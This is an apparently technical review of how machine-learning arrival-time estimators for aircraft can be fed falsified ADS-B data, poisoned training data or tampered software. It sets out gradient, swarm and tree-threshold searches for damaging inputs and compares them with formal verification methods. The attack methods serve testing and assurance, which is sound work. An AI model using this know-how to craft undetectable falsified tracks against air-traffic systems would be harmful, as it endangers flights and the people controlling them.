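
An error in ground speed also distorts the calculated wind, because an aircraft calculates wind from the difference between its airspeed and its ground speed, which usually depends on satellite navigation. Suppose the aircraft in the 23-minute-40-second example has a true headwind of 40 knots, but its receiver gives a ground speed 10 knots too low. The calculated headwind will be 50 knots. If the software adds the extra 10 knots to the headwind on every segment down to the runway, the estimated arrival time will be about 54 seconds too late. An assessment that varies wind and ground speed separately would miss receiver errors that affect both.

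Flight plans pass through airline systems and flow managers, and changes made in flight pass through a text data link to the aircraft. Ghazanfari and colleagues list forged data-link messages and altered navigation databases among the threats. A more ordinary fault occurs when a controller gives the aircraft a shortcut and nobody updates the plan. The plan is then out of date but still authentic, so checking its digital signature would not reveal the error.

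Traffic inputs depend on data from every nearby aircraft, so errors in any of that data can affect them. Interference usually affects a whole area, so these errors may occur together and will not average out. A model without traffic inputs, such as the Singapore model, is still exposed through the planning software around it. If a non-existent aircraft receives an arrival estimate and a landing slot on a runway that accepts one landing every two minutes, each aircraft behind it is delayed by two minutes until someone notices that radar shows nothing there.

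### Corrupted training data and software

False data can also reach the model during training. It changes the model's weights, which changes the estimates even for flights whose inputs are correct. A perturbation set around those inputs cannot represent this error.

False data can enter the training set by accident. The Singapore model's inputs and landing times both come from the tracks, so false positions near the airport could give a training example the wrong inputs and the wrong landing time. If the test flights come from the same period and receivers, they may contain the same errors, and the model will score well on them.

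Ahmed (2025), in *Automatic dependent surveillance-broadcast (ADS-B) anomalous messages and attack type detection*, describes an experiment in which researchers created altered training samples that were hard to spot but disrupted learned detectors of unusual ADS-B data. The experiment did not cover arrival-time models and offered few practical defences.

The software supply chain is a separate route, since someone who can tamper with a supplier's files could replace the weights or alter the code that prepares the inputs. In the Singapore model, changing the table that converts raw values to ranks would shift the estimates even if the weights stayed the same. Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend inventories of software components and stronger controls on suppliers, and security certification standards also address tampering. Local stability tests do not protect against tampering unless the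 tested files are the ones that run.

### What an attacker knows and can change

Security researchers usually distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker may have the full model, including its weights, or may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. An attacker with neither kind of access has to guess how the model behaves. Keeping the model secret offers limited protection, because an outsider could train a similar one on publicly available ADS-B tracks.

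Seeing published estimates is a weaker form of access than being able to query the model. An airline that received PETA's predictions during the live trial saw outputs for real flights but could not submit inputs of its choice.

Knowledge of the model matters mainly for the added error. In the running example, anyone who can make the distance read 1 NM too high and the speed 10 knots too low can cause the 37 seconds of unavoidable error without knowing anything about the model. To find a point where the learned model adds another 58 seconds, they need access to the model, a good imitation of it, or luck.

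An assessment must also state which inputs the attacker can change. An attacker with a radio transmitter can forge positions and speeds but cannot change the weather report or the hour of the day. An attacker with access to a weather data feed can change the weather report but not the positions or speeds. In the Singapore model, the aircraft's direction from the airport is determined by its latitude and longitude, so an attacker who controls the position still cannot set the direction separately. If an assessment lets all thirteen inputs vary independently within numerical limits, it allows attacks with combinations of values that no real data could contain.

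### A physically consistent perturbation set

The inputs must also agree over time. For an aircraft flying straight towards the runway, a simple check compares the distance covered between two reports with the reported speed:

|(D′ₖ₋₁ − D′ₖ) / Δt − v′ₖ| ≤ τ

Here D′ₖ is the reported distance at update k, v′ₖ is the reported ground speed, Δt is the time between updates and τ is the disagreement the check allows for noise. Heading needs a similar check against the direction of movement. The figures below assume updates every 10 seconds and a τ of 20 knots.

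Suppose the aircraft is at 120 NM and 400 knots, and a forger adds 1 NM to the next position and subtracts 10 knots from the speed. The aircraft flies 1.11 NM in 10 seconds, but the reported positions are only 0.11 NM apart, which corresponds to 40 knots. The reported speed is 390 knots, so the check fails by a wide margin. The numerical box of 1 NM and 10 knots allows this sudden change and therefore overstates what an attacker could do unnoticed.

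The same false values can pass the check at every update if the error builds up slowly. At a reported speed of 390 knots, a distance error consistent with that speed grows by 10 NM per hour and reaches 1 NM after six minutes. For the reported values to reach 121 NM and 390 knots when the aircraft is really at 120 NM, the falsification must start about 160 NM out.

Slow drift can also go beyond the box. If the reported speed stays correct and the distance error grows at the 20 knots the check allows, the error reaches 5 NM in 15 minutes. That is five times the limit on distance and enough to make the simple formula's estimate 45 seconds late. The check limits only how fast an error grows, so a limit on its total size has to come from an independent source such as radar, or from how long falsification could continue.

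A realistic perturbation set for an attack therefore consists of whole false tracks, with limits on the disagreement at each update and on the total drift. The assessor computes the estimate at every point along each track and compares it with the tolerance. The Singapore model processes each second separately and keeps no record of earlier positions, so consistency checks would have to run outside it.

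Interference not aimed at the estimator, whether natural or deliberate, needs its own perturbation set because it produces frozen positions, sudden jumps and false tracks such as the circles around Rostov. Runtime plausibility checks may catch many of these errors, but an assessment limited to slow, consistent tracks would not test whether they do.

### Machine-learning detection of gradual falsification

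Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues (2025), in *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B*, tested whether neural networks can recognize slow drift. They took real flight data, with updates every 10 seconds, from the OpenSky Network, a group of volunteer-run receivers. They falsified some of the flights by adding an error that grew with each message by 82 feet of altitude, 1.9 knots of ground speed or 1 degree of heading. The speed error reaches 9.5 knots after five messages and 95 knots after 50, the length of the sequences the detectors examined.

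The researchers compared a transformer with an xLSTM, a network that processes a sequence in order and carries a memory forward. They first trained each network to predict the next message in unaltered traffic. They then trained four copies of it, one to recognize each type of falsification and one for genuine data, and took the answer with the highest probability. They tested the detectors on data from a different day. The F1 score in the table combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks detected.

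| Measure | xLSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score, known types of falsification | 98.9% | 94.3% |
| False-alarm rate, known types | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Missed-attack rate, known types | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| F1 score, new type of falsification | 91.0% | 83.2% |
| Processing delay | 7.26 s | 2.1 s |

The new type briefly froze an aircraft's position and set its speed to zero. Both detectors did worse on it, even though a stationary aircraft in flight is physically absurd and a simple rule would catch it. The xLSTM's delay is within the 5 to 12 seconds that a rotating radar takes to refresh, but Ngamboé and colleagues consider it too long for busy airspace.

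A false-alarm rate of 1.2% is also high for continuous use. Checking 40 aircraft every 10 seconds would take about 346,000 checks a day and produce roughly 4,100 false alarms. Attacks made up much of the test data but are rare in real traffic, so nearly every alarm in operation would be false.

The larger weakness is that each gradual falsification changed only one field. If the reported speed rises while the positions continue as before, the two are inconsistent, and the networks may have learned to detect that inconsistency. The study did not test a track in which position, speed and heading drift together, which is the case that matters most for an arrival-time estimator.

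Ying and colleagues examined the radio signal instead of the message content. Their network detected 99.34% of messages from a ground-based forger and falsely flagged 0.43% of genuine ones. However, they recorded the genuine messages outdoors and the forged ones in a shielded chamber, so the network may have partly learned to distinguish the two settings. This kind of detector also cannot catch a real aircraft that broadcasts a spoofed position, because the signal is genuine.

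### Easier targets than an arrival estimate

An attacker who can falsify surveillance data has more damaging targets than an arrival-time model. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe non-existent aircraft that trigger false instructions from collision-avoidance systems, which could make a crew climb or descend immediately. Shifting an arrival estimate by 95 seconds would do much less harm, so there is good reason to doubt that anyone would obtain a copy of an estimator and search it for weak points.

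Most false inputs are probably not aimed at the estimator, but they still matter. ICAO's technical paper states that interference in or near conflict zones did not appear to target civil aviation intentionally, and CANSO agrees. Interference still affected 41,282 flights in April 2025, and any software that used their data was exposed to it too.

Interference affects tens of thousands of flights a month, so it may sometimes produce by chance the kind of bad input that an attacker would search for. If the limit on the model's worst-case error is within the tolerance, it covers both attacks and accidents. If the worst error exceeds the tolerance, the operator needs to know how often interference produces inputs that cause such errors and how hard those inputs are for an attacker to find.

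## Searching for inputs that cause large errors

Testers look for a regressor's worst case by carrying out the search that an attacker would. For an input x with the right answer y, they look for the change δ that will

maximize |f(x + δ) − y| over all δ in the perturbation set.

Here δ is the change itself, not the limit on its size as in the definition of local stability. The search returns a specific bad input and the error it causes, which testers compare with the tolerance. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) gives the general form, in which any loss measure can replace the absolute error.

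Some testers compare the altered output with the model's original output instead of with y. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks that steer cars and control their speed, and counts an attack as successful if the difference exceeds a preset threshold. The two comparisons can give different results. If an estimate is 30 seconds late on true data and false data make it another 50 seconds later, the output changes by only 50 seconds, but the planning software has to handle the total error of 80 seconds.

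### Pushing the estimate later, earlier or to a chosen time

Late and early errors have different consequences, so testers should search for them separately. They maximize f(x + δ) to make the estimated arrival time later and minimize f(x + δ) to make it earlier. They can also minimize |f(x + δ) − t| to move the estimate toward a chosen time t. An attacker might do this to swap two aircraft in the planned landing order.

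In the running example, the exact formula's estimate can be up to 37 seconds late or, at 119 NM and 410 knots, 35 seconds early. If the planner accepts estimates up to 90 seconds late but only 30 seconds early, the formula passes the search for late errors but fails the search for early ones. A single search for the largest absolute error would return the 37-second case, which is within the limit, and miss the failure.

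Researchers use different names for these attacks. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) divides attacks on regressors into untargeted, semi-targeted and targeted, while Zhang and colleagues call an attack targeted if it pushes the output in a chosen direction. Success rates for "targeted" attacks may therefore refer to tasks of very different difficulty.

### The one-step gradient method

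The gradient of a model is the list of slopes of its output with respect to each input. Standard software can calculate it for a neural network in a single backward pass through the layers. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses only the sign of each slope and moves every input to its limit in the direction that increases the error. To push the output up, the change is

δ = r · sign(∇f(x))

where ∇f(x) is the gradient and r is the limit on each input after scaling. In units of 1 NM and 10 knots, r is 1. The arrival formula has slopes of +9 seconds per unit of distance and −27 seconds per unit of speed, so the method adds 1 NM and subtracts 10 knots. The slopes predict a shift of 36 seconds, close to the actual 37.

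The method needs a slope to follow at the starting point. If testers measure error as the absolute difference from the model's original output, the error is zero at the start and has no slope there. They can avoid this by searching separately for inputs that raise the output and inputs that lower it, or by starting from a random point nearby.

One step works well on the arrival formula because its slopes barely change within the perturbation set. A learned model's slopes can change more. Suppose a model's estimate becomes 10 seconds later for each knot the reported speed falls from 400 to 394, then 10 seconds earlier for each knot it falls below 394. FGSM steps straight to 390 knots, where the error is 20 seconds, and misses the worst error, which is 60 seconds at 394 knots.

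### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead of one large one. The name comes from minimizing a loss, but an attack uses the same procedure to increase the error:

1. Start at the original input or at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Calculate the gradient of the error at the current point.
3. Move each input a small step in the direction that increases the error.
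4. If the new point is outside the perturbation set, replace it with the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, recording the largest error found.
6. Run the whole procedure again from other starting points.

In the example above, steps of 2.5 knots lead to 397.5, 395 and then 392.5 knots, with errors of 25, 50 and 45 seconds. The slope has reversed at 392.5 knots, so the next step goes back to 395. Halving the step size then leads to 393.75 knots and an error of 57.5 seconds. With a tolerance of 45 seconds, the model passes the one-step test but fails this one, although neither search reaches the true maximum error of 60 seconds.

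When each input has its own fixed limits, the projection resets any value outside them to the nearest limit, so a distance of 121.5 NM becomes 121 NM if the upper limit is 121 NM. This would not work for the false tracks described earlier, in which position and speed must agree at every update, because resetting one value could make it inconsistent with the others. The tester instead has to find the nearest track that passes all the checks. For the straight-line check on distance and speed, this is a standard optimization problem because every constraint is linear.

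Searching for these inputs takes little computing power. The model in *Efficient Real-Time Aircraft ETA Prediction via Feature Tokenization Transformer* makes about 770,000 estimates a second. If calculating a gradient takes three times as long as making an estimate, a search of 1,000 steps takes about 4 milliseconds. A day with 40 aircraft in range produces about 3.5 million estimates, and searching around every one would take about four hours.

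The same procedure can search for a universal perturbation, a single change that causes errors on many inputs. Zhang and colleagues added one faint pattern to whole driving videos and caused steering errors above 3.5 degrees on 96.3% of images. The average error was 29.2 degrees for one network and 3.54 degrees for another, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's. In aviation, a comparable test would apply the same speed or position error to every aircraft in an area, as interference might.

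### Searching boosted trees

A boosted-tree model's output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide a search. Testers can instead use the thresholds at which the trees split. If 12 distance thresholds and 20 speed thresholds lie inside the perturbation set, they divide it into 13 × 21 = 273 rectangles. The output is constant within each rectangle, so 273 evaluations find the exact worst case. Thirteen inputs with ten thresholds each would give about 35 trillion regions, too many to check individually.

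For larger models, testers can use searches that need only the model's outputs. Particle swarm optimization scatters candidate inputs across the perturbation set, then moves each one towards both the point where it caused its largest error and the point where any candidate caused the largest error so far. A genetic algorithm combines parts of the inputs that cause the largest errors and changes some values at random. *DTP-Attack* (2026), which attacks models that predict the paths of road vehicles, also needs no gradients or knowledge of the model's internals.

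In 2022, Ben Braiek and colleagues compared three such searches on neural networks for two aircraft systems. One network predicts an aircraft's angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and its data came from 1,338 steady flight conditions. The other predicts the skin temperature of a heated wing, and its data came from only 90. The searches looked for violations of physical rules, such as the rule that a heavier aircraft at the same speed needs a larger angle of attack. The researchers counted only inputs within the aircraft's operating limits. Each method generated about 903,000 inputs per network.

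| Search method | Violations found, angle of attack | Violations found, wing temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 25,134 | 3,885 |
| Random sampling | 3,186 | 67 |
| Genetic algorithm | 2,161 | 56 |

Random sampling found a violation in the wing-temperature network about once in 13,400 attempts. At that rate, a test with 10,000 random inputs would have nearly an even chance of finding none. The genetic algorithm, though more elaborate, did worse than random sampling on both networks.

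The counts exclude duplicates, which made up 82% of the violations that the swarm generated for wing temperature. The swarm kept returning to the same places, so its high count may come from a few small regions. The counts also don't measure the size of the worst violation, which is needed for a comparison with a tolerance. Although the researchers tested only neural networks, all three methods would also work on boosted trees.

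### Attacks on aircraft trajectory predictors

Trajectory predictors estimate where an aircraft will be next. In an early study, *New Reliability Studies of Data-Driven Aircraft Trajectory Prediction*, Hashemi, Botez and Grigorie (2020) attacked six of them. They trained the models on FAA traffic data from 1,676 flights. Each model used latitude, longitude, altitude, speed and time to predict the next latitude, longitude, altitude and time. Two models used older methods, logistic regression and support vector regression, and four were neural networks.

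The researchers looked for a small input change that moved the output by more than a threshold. Their fooling rate is the share of altered inputs that made a model's prediction count as wrong. They then retrained the models on a mix of original and altered inputs under three settings. The ranges in the table cover all three.

| Model | Mean input change | Mean output change | Fooling rate before retraining | Fooling rate after retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
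|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0103 | 59 | 100% | 83–86% | 65–69% |
| Support vector regression | 0.0174 | 126 | 100% | 76–77% | 53–57% |
| Fully connected network | 0.0139 | 207 | 100% | 79–80% | 62–64% |
| Convolutional network | 0.0165 | 67 | 100% | 81–82% | 57–61% |
| Recurrent network | 0.0237 | 106 | 100% | 78–81% | 58–60% |
| LSTM (recurrent network with longer memory) | 0.0142 | 92 | 100% | 73–79% | 59–62% |

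The study's 100% fooling rate depends on the threshold it used. The study gives the input and output changes without units, so readers cannot convert them into miles or minutes and compare them with an operational tolerance. It also does not report how often random input changes of the same size would have pushed the output past the threshold.

Hashemi and colleagues conclude that the two older methods were more robust than the neural networks, but the evidence is mixed. Altered inputs created with one model and tried on another fooled the older methods about 87% of the time and the networks 88% to 94%. However, logistic regression took the smallest input change to fool of all six models and had the highest fooling rate after retraining.

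The more useful finding is that bad inputs transfer between models. Success rates for individual pairs ranged from 78% to 98%, even between very different kinds of model, so bad inputs that an attacker finds on a substitute model may also work on the real estimator. Testers can use the same approach on boosted trees by finding bad inputs for a neural network that imitates the trees, then trying those inputs on the trees.

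In a later study from Amsterdam, *The attack and defense on aircraft trajectory prediction algorithms*, van Iersel, Murrieta-Mendoza and colleagues (2022) compared a neural network, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and gradient-boosted trees at predicting an aircraft's future heading. They found that the boosted trees were the most robust and that retraining on altered inputs may help against weak attacks. Comparisons like this depend on how the attack handles trees. If the altered inputs are computed from a neural network's gradient, the attack is designed for the network and only transferred to the trees. The trees' advantage might then shrink under a search that uses their own thresholds.

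More recently, researchers have tried to make attacks harder to notice. In *Dynamic Quasi-Hyperbolic Momentum Iterative Attack With Small Perturbation for 4D-Flight Trajectory Prediction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked four models that predict an aircraft's position over time from ADS-B data. Their method follows the gradient in repeated steps of varying size, carries part of each step's direction into the next (momentum), and keeps the changes smooth and sparse. They report that very small changes disrupted the predictions of all four models. However, a check that compares positions with reported speeds may still detect smooth changes.

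### From trajectories to arrival times

No adversarial attack on an aviation arrival-time regressor appears to have been published as of December 2026, so the closest evidence comes from trajectory prediction, which uses much the same data. *Event-Driven Spatiotemporal Computing for Robust Flight Arrival Time Prediction* (2026) describes an arrival-time estimator with a mean error of 49.27 seconds on recorded flights. Its inputs are data on the nearest aircraft and a sequence of ADS-B reports (for example, 60), each containing longitude, latitude, altitude, ground speed, heading and vertical rate. An attacker who can falsify a trajectory predictor's inputs can therefore falsify most of this estimator's inputs in the same way, and the same search methods apply.

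The size of the errors in short-term trajectory prediction does not carry over to arrival-time estimation. A short-term trajectory predictor estimates a position close to the current one, while an arrival estimate also depends on the route and on what controllers will do later. A small change in position might lead an estimator to match a western arrival at Changi to the other of the two clusters of landing times, shifting its estimate by minutes. Inputs near the boundary between such clusters would be good starting points for a search.

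The model with 60 reports is also technically difficult to test because it is a spiking neural network, whose units output one when their accumulated input crosses a threshold and zero otherwise. Like a decision tree, such a unit has no useful gradient, so the developers trained the model with a smooth approximation. An attack could use the same approximation, but its steps might go in the wrong direction. Testers should therefore also try a search that needs no gradient before they call the model robust.

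### Why random noise is a weaker test

Many robustness tests add random noise to the inputs and measure the average error. *Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tested AeroSense this way. AeroSense predicts how many aircraft will be in two regions around an airport during the next 15 minutes, and an air traffic authority already uses it as a supplementary monitoring tool. One test added noise to 8 of the 18 inputs for each aircraft, with a standard deviation of up to 0.20 on the normalized scale, and another removed up to 30% of the aircraft at random. AeroSense's average error rose more slowly than that of two similar models.

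These results measure the effect of ordinary sensor noise and missing data, not the worst case. AeroSense adds up contributions from all the aircraft, and independent errors in a sum partly cancel. Suppose it is tracking 40 aircraft, which gives 320 noisy inputs, and a typical error in any one input changes the forecast by 0.02 aircraft. If the effects simply add, random errors typically change the forecast by 0.02 × √320, or about 0.4 aircraft. If an attacker makes every error push the forecast in the same direction, the change is 0.02 × 320, or 6.4 aircraft. AeroSense's mean error on clean data is about 1.3 aircraft in one region and 1.4 in the other, so the random effect would be hard to notice, while the adversarial effect would be several times the mean error.

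The gap grows with the square root of the number of inputs when all of them matter equally, so noise tests are especially misleading for models with many inputs. The error also depends on which aircraft are missing. Wang and colleagues found that removing aircraft from inside the controlled area increased the error much more than removing them from outside it. An attacker could choose the individual aircraft whose absence would increase the error most.

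Hashemi and colleagues tested whether adversarial inputs resemble noise. They scored each input by its distances from its nearest neighbours in the data. A simple classifier using these scores distinguished adversarial inputs from original and noisy ones with 84% to 88% accuracy. Adversarial inputs were therefore distinct from noise, and random sampling would seldom find them.

### Adversarial training and its cost

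Adversarial training uses the search as part of the training process. At each update, the software looks for a damaging change to every example in the current batch and then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error on the altered inputs. In effect, it minimizes the average worst-case error:

minimize, over the weights, the average of max |f(x + δ) − y|

The maximum is over the perturbation set around each training example. Because every update includes a search for this maximum, training with ten gradient steps per example takes roughly ten times as long as ordinary training.

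The usual training target for an altered input is the original answer, y, which can make a regressor insensitive to real changes.

Ben Braiek and colleagues avoided this by penalizing only changes in the wrong direction. When a rule requires the output to rise from f(x) to a higher value f(x′), the penalty is

max(0, f(x) − f(x′) − tolerance)²

so the model incurs no penalty unless its output falls by more than the tolerance. They retrained the angle-of-attack network on the violations that the swarm had found in the training data. Violations in separate validation data fell from 39,551 to 5,747, but the network's ordinary error doubled, from about 0.5 to 1.0 degrees. Retraining on the genetic algorithm's examples instead reduced that method's violations from 2,850 to 636 and lowered the ordinary error by 11%. The cost in accuracy therefore depends on which bad examples the training includes,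 and sometimes there is none.

Bombardier's engineers considered the less accurate network potentially more useful because it followed the physical rules more consistently. However, the researchers retested only the violations they had already found and did not run a new search on the retrained network. Retraining reduced these known violations by about 80%, but it may have created new ones elsewhere.

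The benefit of adversarial training also depends on the type of model. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, it made a convolutional network significantly more robust but had only a small effect on an LSTM, although the two models had different forecasting tasks. The trajectory predictors that Hashemi and colleagues retrained still had fooling rates of 73% to 86%, and their ordinary errors increased. Adversarial training can reduce a model's worst errors but does not guarantee a limit on them.

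### What a failed search leaves open

A search can prove that a model is unsafe by finding one realistic input with an error above the tolerance, but failing to find one does not prove that the model is safe. If the largest error found is 50 seconds, the worst case is at least 50 seconds and may be much more.

Testers can learn more from a search that finds no large errors by checking the search itself. They can plant a known fault in a copy of the model and see whether the search finds it. They can also increase the number of steps and starting points until the largest error stops growing. If a gradient search does no better than random sampling, its gradient may be useless.

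Running several different attacks and keeping the worst result also helps to find large errors. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest input change that causes a failure instead of the largest error within a fixed set of changes. For an arrival-time model, such an attack might show that a position error of 0.4 NM is enough to push the predicted time outside the tolerance. An operator could then compare that distance with the accuracy of its surveillance data.

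Even a careful combination of attacks can miss large errors confined to a very small region. Suppose a boosted-tree model makes a large error only when each of four inputs lies within a particular band, and each band covers 1/200 of that input's permitted range. The region fills one part in 1.6 billion of the perturbation set. If the output is flat everywhere else, gradient and swarm methods get no information about where the region is, and a million random samples would have less than one chance in a thousand of hitting it. Ruling out such an error requires a method that accounts for every point in the set.

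## Proving limits on a model's output

Formal verification checks a whole input set rather than individual points, so it can rule out errors in even the smallest region of that set. An engineer gives the verifier the trained model, the input set and a permitted output range. The verifier then proves that every input in the set produces an output within the range, returns a counterexample whose output falls outside it, or stops without an answer. For local stability, the input set is the perturbation set around a point x, and the permitted range runs from f(x) − ε to f(x) + ε.

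Verifiers differ in soundness and completeness, the two qualities that *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) treats as most important for safety. A sound verifier never certifies a false property, and a complete verifier certifies every true property if given enough time. Complete verification takes a lot of computation, so most tools try a faster, incomplete method first.

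### Interval propagation on a small network

The network below has two inputs and two hidden units. Each hidden unit applies a ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero.

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2 + 0.05)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

y = 10·h1 − 6·h2

Both inputs can lie anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1, and the permitted range for y is −1.0 to 2.6.

Interval propagation carries a lower and an upper limit through each step of the calculation:

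1. The value x1 − x2 + 0.05 lies between −0.15 and 0.25, so h1 lies between 0 and 0.25.
2. The value x1 + x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. The lowest possible y is 10 × 0 − 6 × 0.2 = −1.2, and the highest is 10 × 0.25 − 6 × 0 = 2.5.

The lower limit of −1.2 is outside the permitted range, so the method cannot certify the network. It has not found a fault either, because no input produces −1.2. Interval propagation combines the smallest h1 with the largest h2, even though no single input gives both. For h2 to reach 0.2, both inputs must be 0.1, but then h1 is 0.05 and y is −0.7. The true minimum is −0.9, at x1 = 0.05 and x2 = 0.1, which is within the permitted range, so the network is safe.

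Smaller input sets give tighter limits. If the engineer cuts each input's range into 16 equal pieces and runs the method on all 256 boxes, the lowest limit is −0.975, which proves the property. Eight pieces per input are not enough. This approach works for two inputs, but 16 pieces for each of the Singapore arrival model's thirteen inputs would make about 4.5 quadrillion boxes.

### Linear relaxation

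Linear relaxation tracks how each hidden unit depends on the inputs. It encloses every ReLU between two straight lines. This gives two linear formulas for the whole network, one always below the output and one always above it. The lowest and highest values of a linear formula over a box of inputs are easy to calculate. CROWN and DeepPoly, which Ducoffe and colleagues treat as equivalent, derive the formulas by working backward from the output to the inputs.

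In the example, a lower limit on y needs a line below h1 and a line above h2. The input to h2 runs from −0.2 to 0.2, so the line 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.1 touches the ReLU at both ends and lies above it in between. For h1, any line through zero with a slope s between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU. Substituting both lines gives

y ≥ 10·s·(x1 − x2 + 0.05) − 6·(0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.1)

At s = 0.3 the x1 terms cancel, leaving y ≥ −6·x2 − 0.45. The lowest value is −1.05, at x2 = 0.1.

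The lower limit depends heavily on the slope s. A common rule sets s to 1 when more of the ReLU's input range is above zero than below, as it is for h1. This gives a lower limit of −2.1, which is worse than the one from interval propagation. A slope of 0 gives −1.2 again. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the limits. The best slope here is 0.3, which gives −1.05, so relaxing each ReLU separately still can't prove the required limit of −1.0.

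The backward calculation takes at best about as much computation as a gradient, according to Ducoffe's 2024 slides. It also requires limits on every ReLU's input before the lines can be drawn. In *Introducing DECOMON Verification for Neural Networks* (Ducoffe, 2025), an Airbus tutorial, these limits come either from a forward method such as interval propagation or from first running the backward method on the earlier layers.

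### Exact methods

Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear formula. The example has four cases.

| h1 | h2 | Formula for y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 10·x1 − 10·x2 + 0.5 | 0 to 2.5 |
| Off | On | −6·x1 − 6·x2 | −0.9 to 0 |
| On | On | 4·x1 − 16·x2 + 0.5 | −0.9 to 2.5 |

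The output therefore runs from −0.9 to 2.5, and the property holds. If the permitted range started at −0.8 instead, an exact method would return x1 = 0.05 and x2 = 0.1 as a counterexample. Interval propagation would be inconclusive for both permitted ranges.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) writes these cases as constraints for a standard optimization program. For h1, with a1 standing for x1 − x2 + 0.05 and d1 for a variable that must be 0 or 1, the constraints are:

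- h1 ≥ 0 and h1 ≥ a1
- h1 ≤ 0.25·d1
- h1 ≤ a1 + 0.15·(1 − d1)

When d1 is 1, these constraints force h1 to equal a1, and when d1 is 0, they force h1 to be 0. The constants 0.25 and 0.15 come from interval propagation. The engineer adds a constraint that y is outside the permitted range and has the program search for a solution. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property is proved.

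Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers search the same cases by combining logical deduction with linear arithmetic. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes an early success, the verification of safety properties of a neural network for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system.

Branch and bound combines relaxation with case splitting. In the example, splitting on h2 alone is enough. If x1 + x2 is negative, h2 is zero and y cannot be negative. Otherwise h2 equals x1 + x2 exactly, and a slope of 0.6 for h1 gives y ≥ −12·x2 + 0.3, which is never below −0.9.

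| Method | Range found in the example | Complete? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −1.2 to 2.5 | No | Similar to making one estimate |
| Linear relaxation, common slope rule | −2.1 to 2.5 | No | Similar to computing a gradient, at best |
| Linear relaxation, best slopes | −1.05 to 2.5 | No | Many repetitions of the line above |
| MILP, SMT, or branch and bound run to the end | −0.9 to 2.5 | Yes | Can double with each extra ReLU |

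The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. A network with 330 ReLUs, the number in Airbus's stress model, has up to 2 × 10⁹⁹ on-off combinations. In practice, many ReLUs stay on or stay off throughout a small input set, so the solver has to split only the others.

These exact methods rely on networks made of linear pieces. They also work on boosted trees, because each threshold is a yes-or-no choice. The check of 273 rectangles in the earlier tree example was already a proof. The Singapore arrival model is harder to verify because its attention mechanism multiplies quantities that both depend on the inputs. A verifier can bound such products above and below with linear functions and split their ranges, but it cannot reduce them to a finite list of linear cases.

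An engineer can also ask how large the input set can become before the property fails. In the example, y stays within its permitted range until the inputs can vary by 0.105 in either direction, at which point it reaches its upper limit of 2.6. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, to measure this kind of margin for networks that detect faults in satellites.

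### Airbus's stress surrogate

Before Airbus adopted formal methods for its stress surrogate, its engineers assessed local stability by sampling random inputs near each test point. With 216 loads varying at once, sampling was slow and could cover only part of the perturbation set. Ducoffe and colleagues replaced it with a sequence of three methods, each applied only to the points that the previous one had left undecided:

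1. Projected gradient descent, with 20 steps, looks for a change in the loads that pushes any of the 81 stresses out of its permitted band. It attacks each output separately, once upward and once downward.
2. CROWN calculates limits on all the outputs and certifies the point if they are inside the bands.
3. A MILP solver decides the remaining points, with a time limit of 300 seconds each. A single query asks whether any output can leave its band.

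The networks have two hidden layers of 165 ReLUs each. The table compares a network trained for two epochs (passes through the training data) with one trained for 500. Each was tested at 1,000 points.

| Result | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Points where the attack found a violation | 442 | 448 |
| Points that CROWN proved stable | 554 | 529 |
| Points that MILP proved stable | 4 | 23 |
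| Time for the MILP stage | 3.9 s | 307 s |
| Time for all three stages | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time using MILP alone on every point | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The sequence settled every point, and no query reached the time limit. The exact stage found no violations that the attack had missed, so in this case the attack, a fairly simple search, had already found every unstable point, though only the proofs could establish this. Ducoffe and colleagues expect that more stable models may need stronger attacks, because their remaining weak points will be harder to find.

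Longer training made verification harder without making the network more stable. CROWN left 23 points undecided instead of 4, and the solver took about 13 seconds on each instead of one second. A development team that tests only an early version of a network could badly underestimate how long the final one will take to verify.

The results also showed where to improve the model, because some outputs were much easier to attack than others. According to Ducoffe's slides, about 40% of the outputs were problematic. The team then tried certified training, in which the software calculates output limits over the whole perturbation set during training and penalizes the network when those limits exceed the permitted band. Separate networks for five of the worst outputs had attack success rates only 5–10% lower than earlier models.

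### ForMuLA and the bearing-life estimator

EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace examined formal methods in a joint project, Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), which reported in April 2023. Their example was a convolutional neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings from sensor readings over a window of time. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error would not directly affect an aircraft in flight.

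Collins published three versions of the network as a test case for verifiers, which Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, introduce. The properties fall into three groups:

- Stability limits how far the estimate can move when between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity requires the estimate to move in the right direction, or not at all, when readings shift by 5% to 20%.
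- If-then properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in stated ranges.

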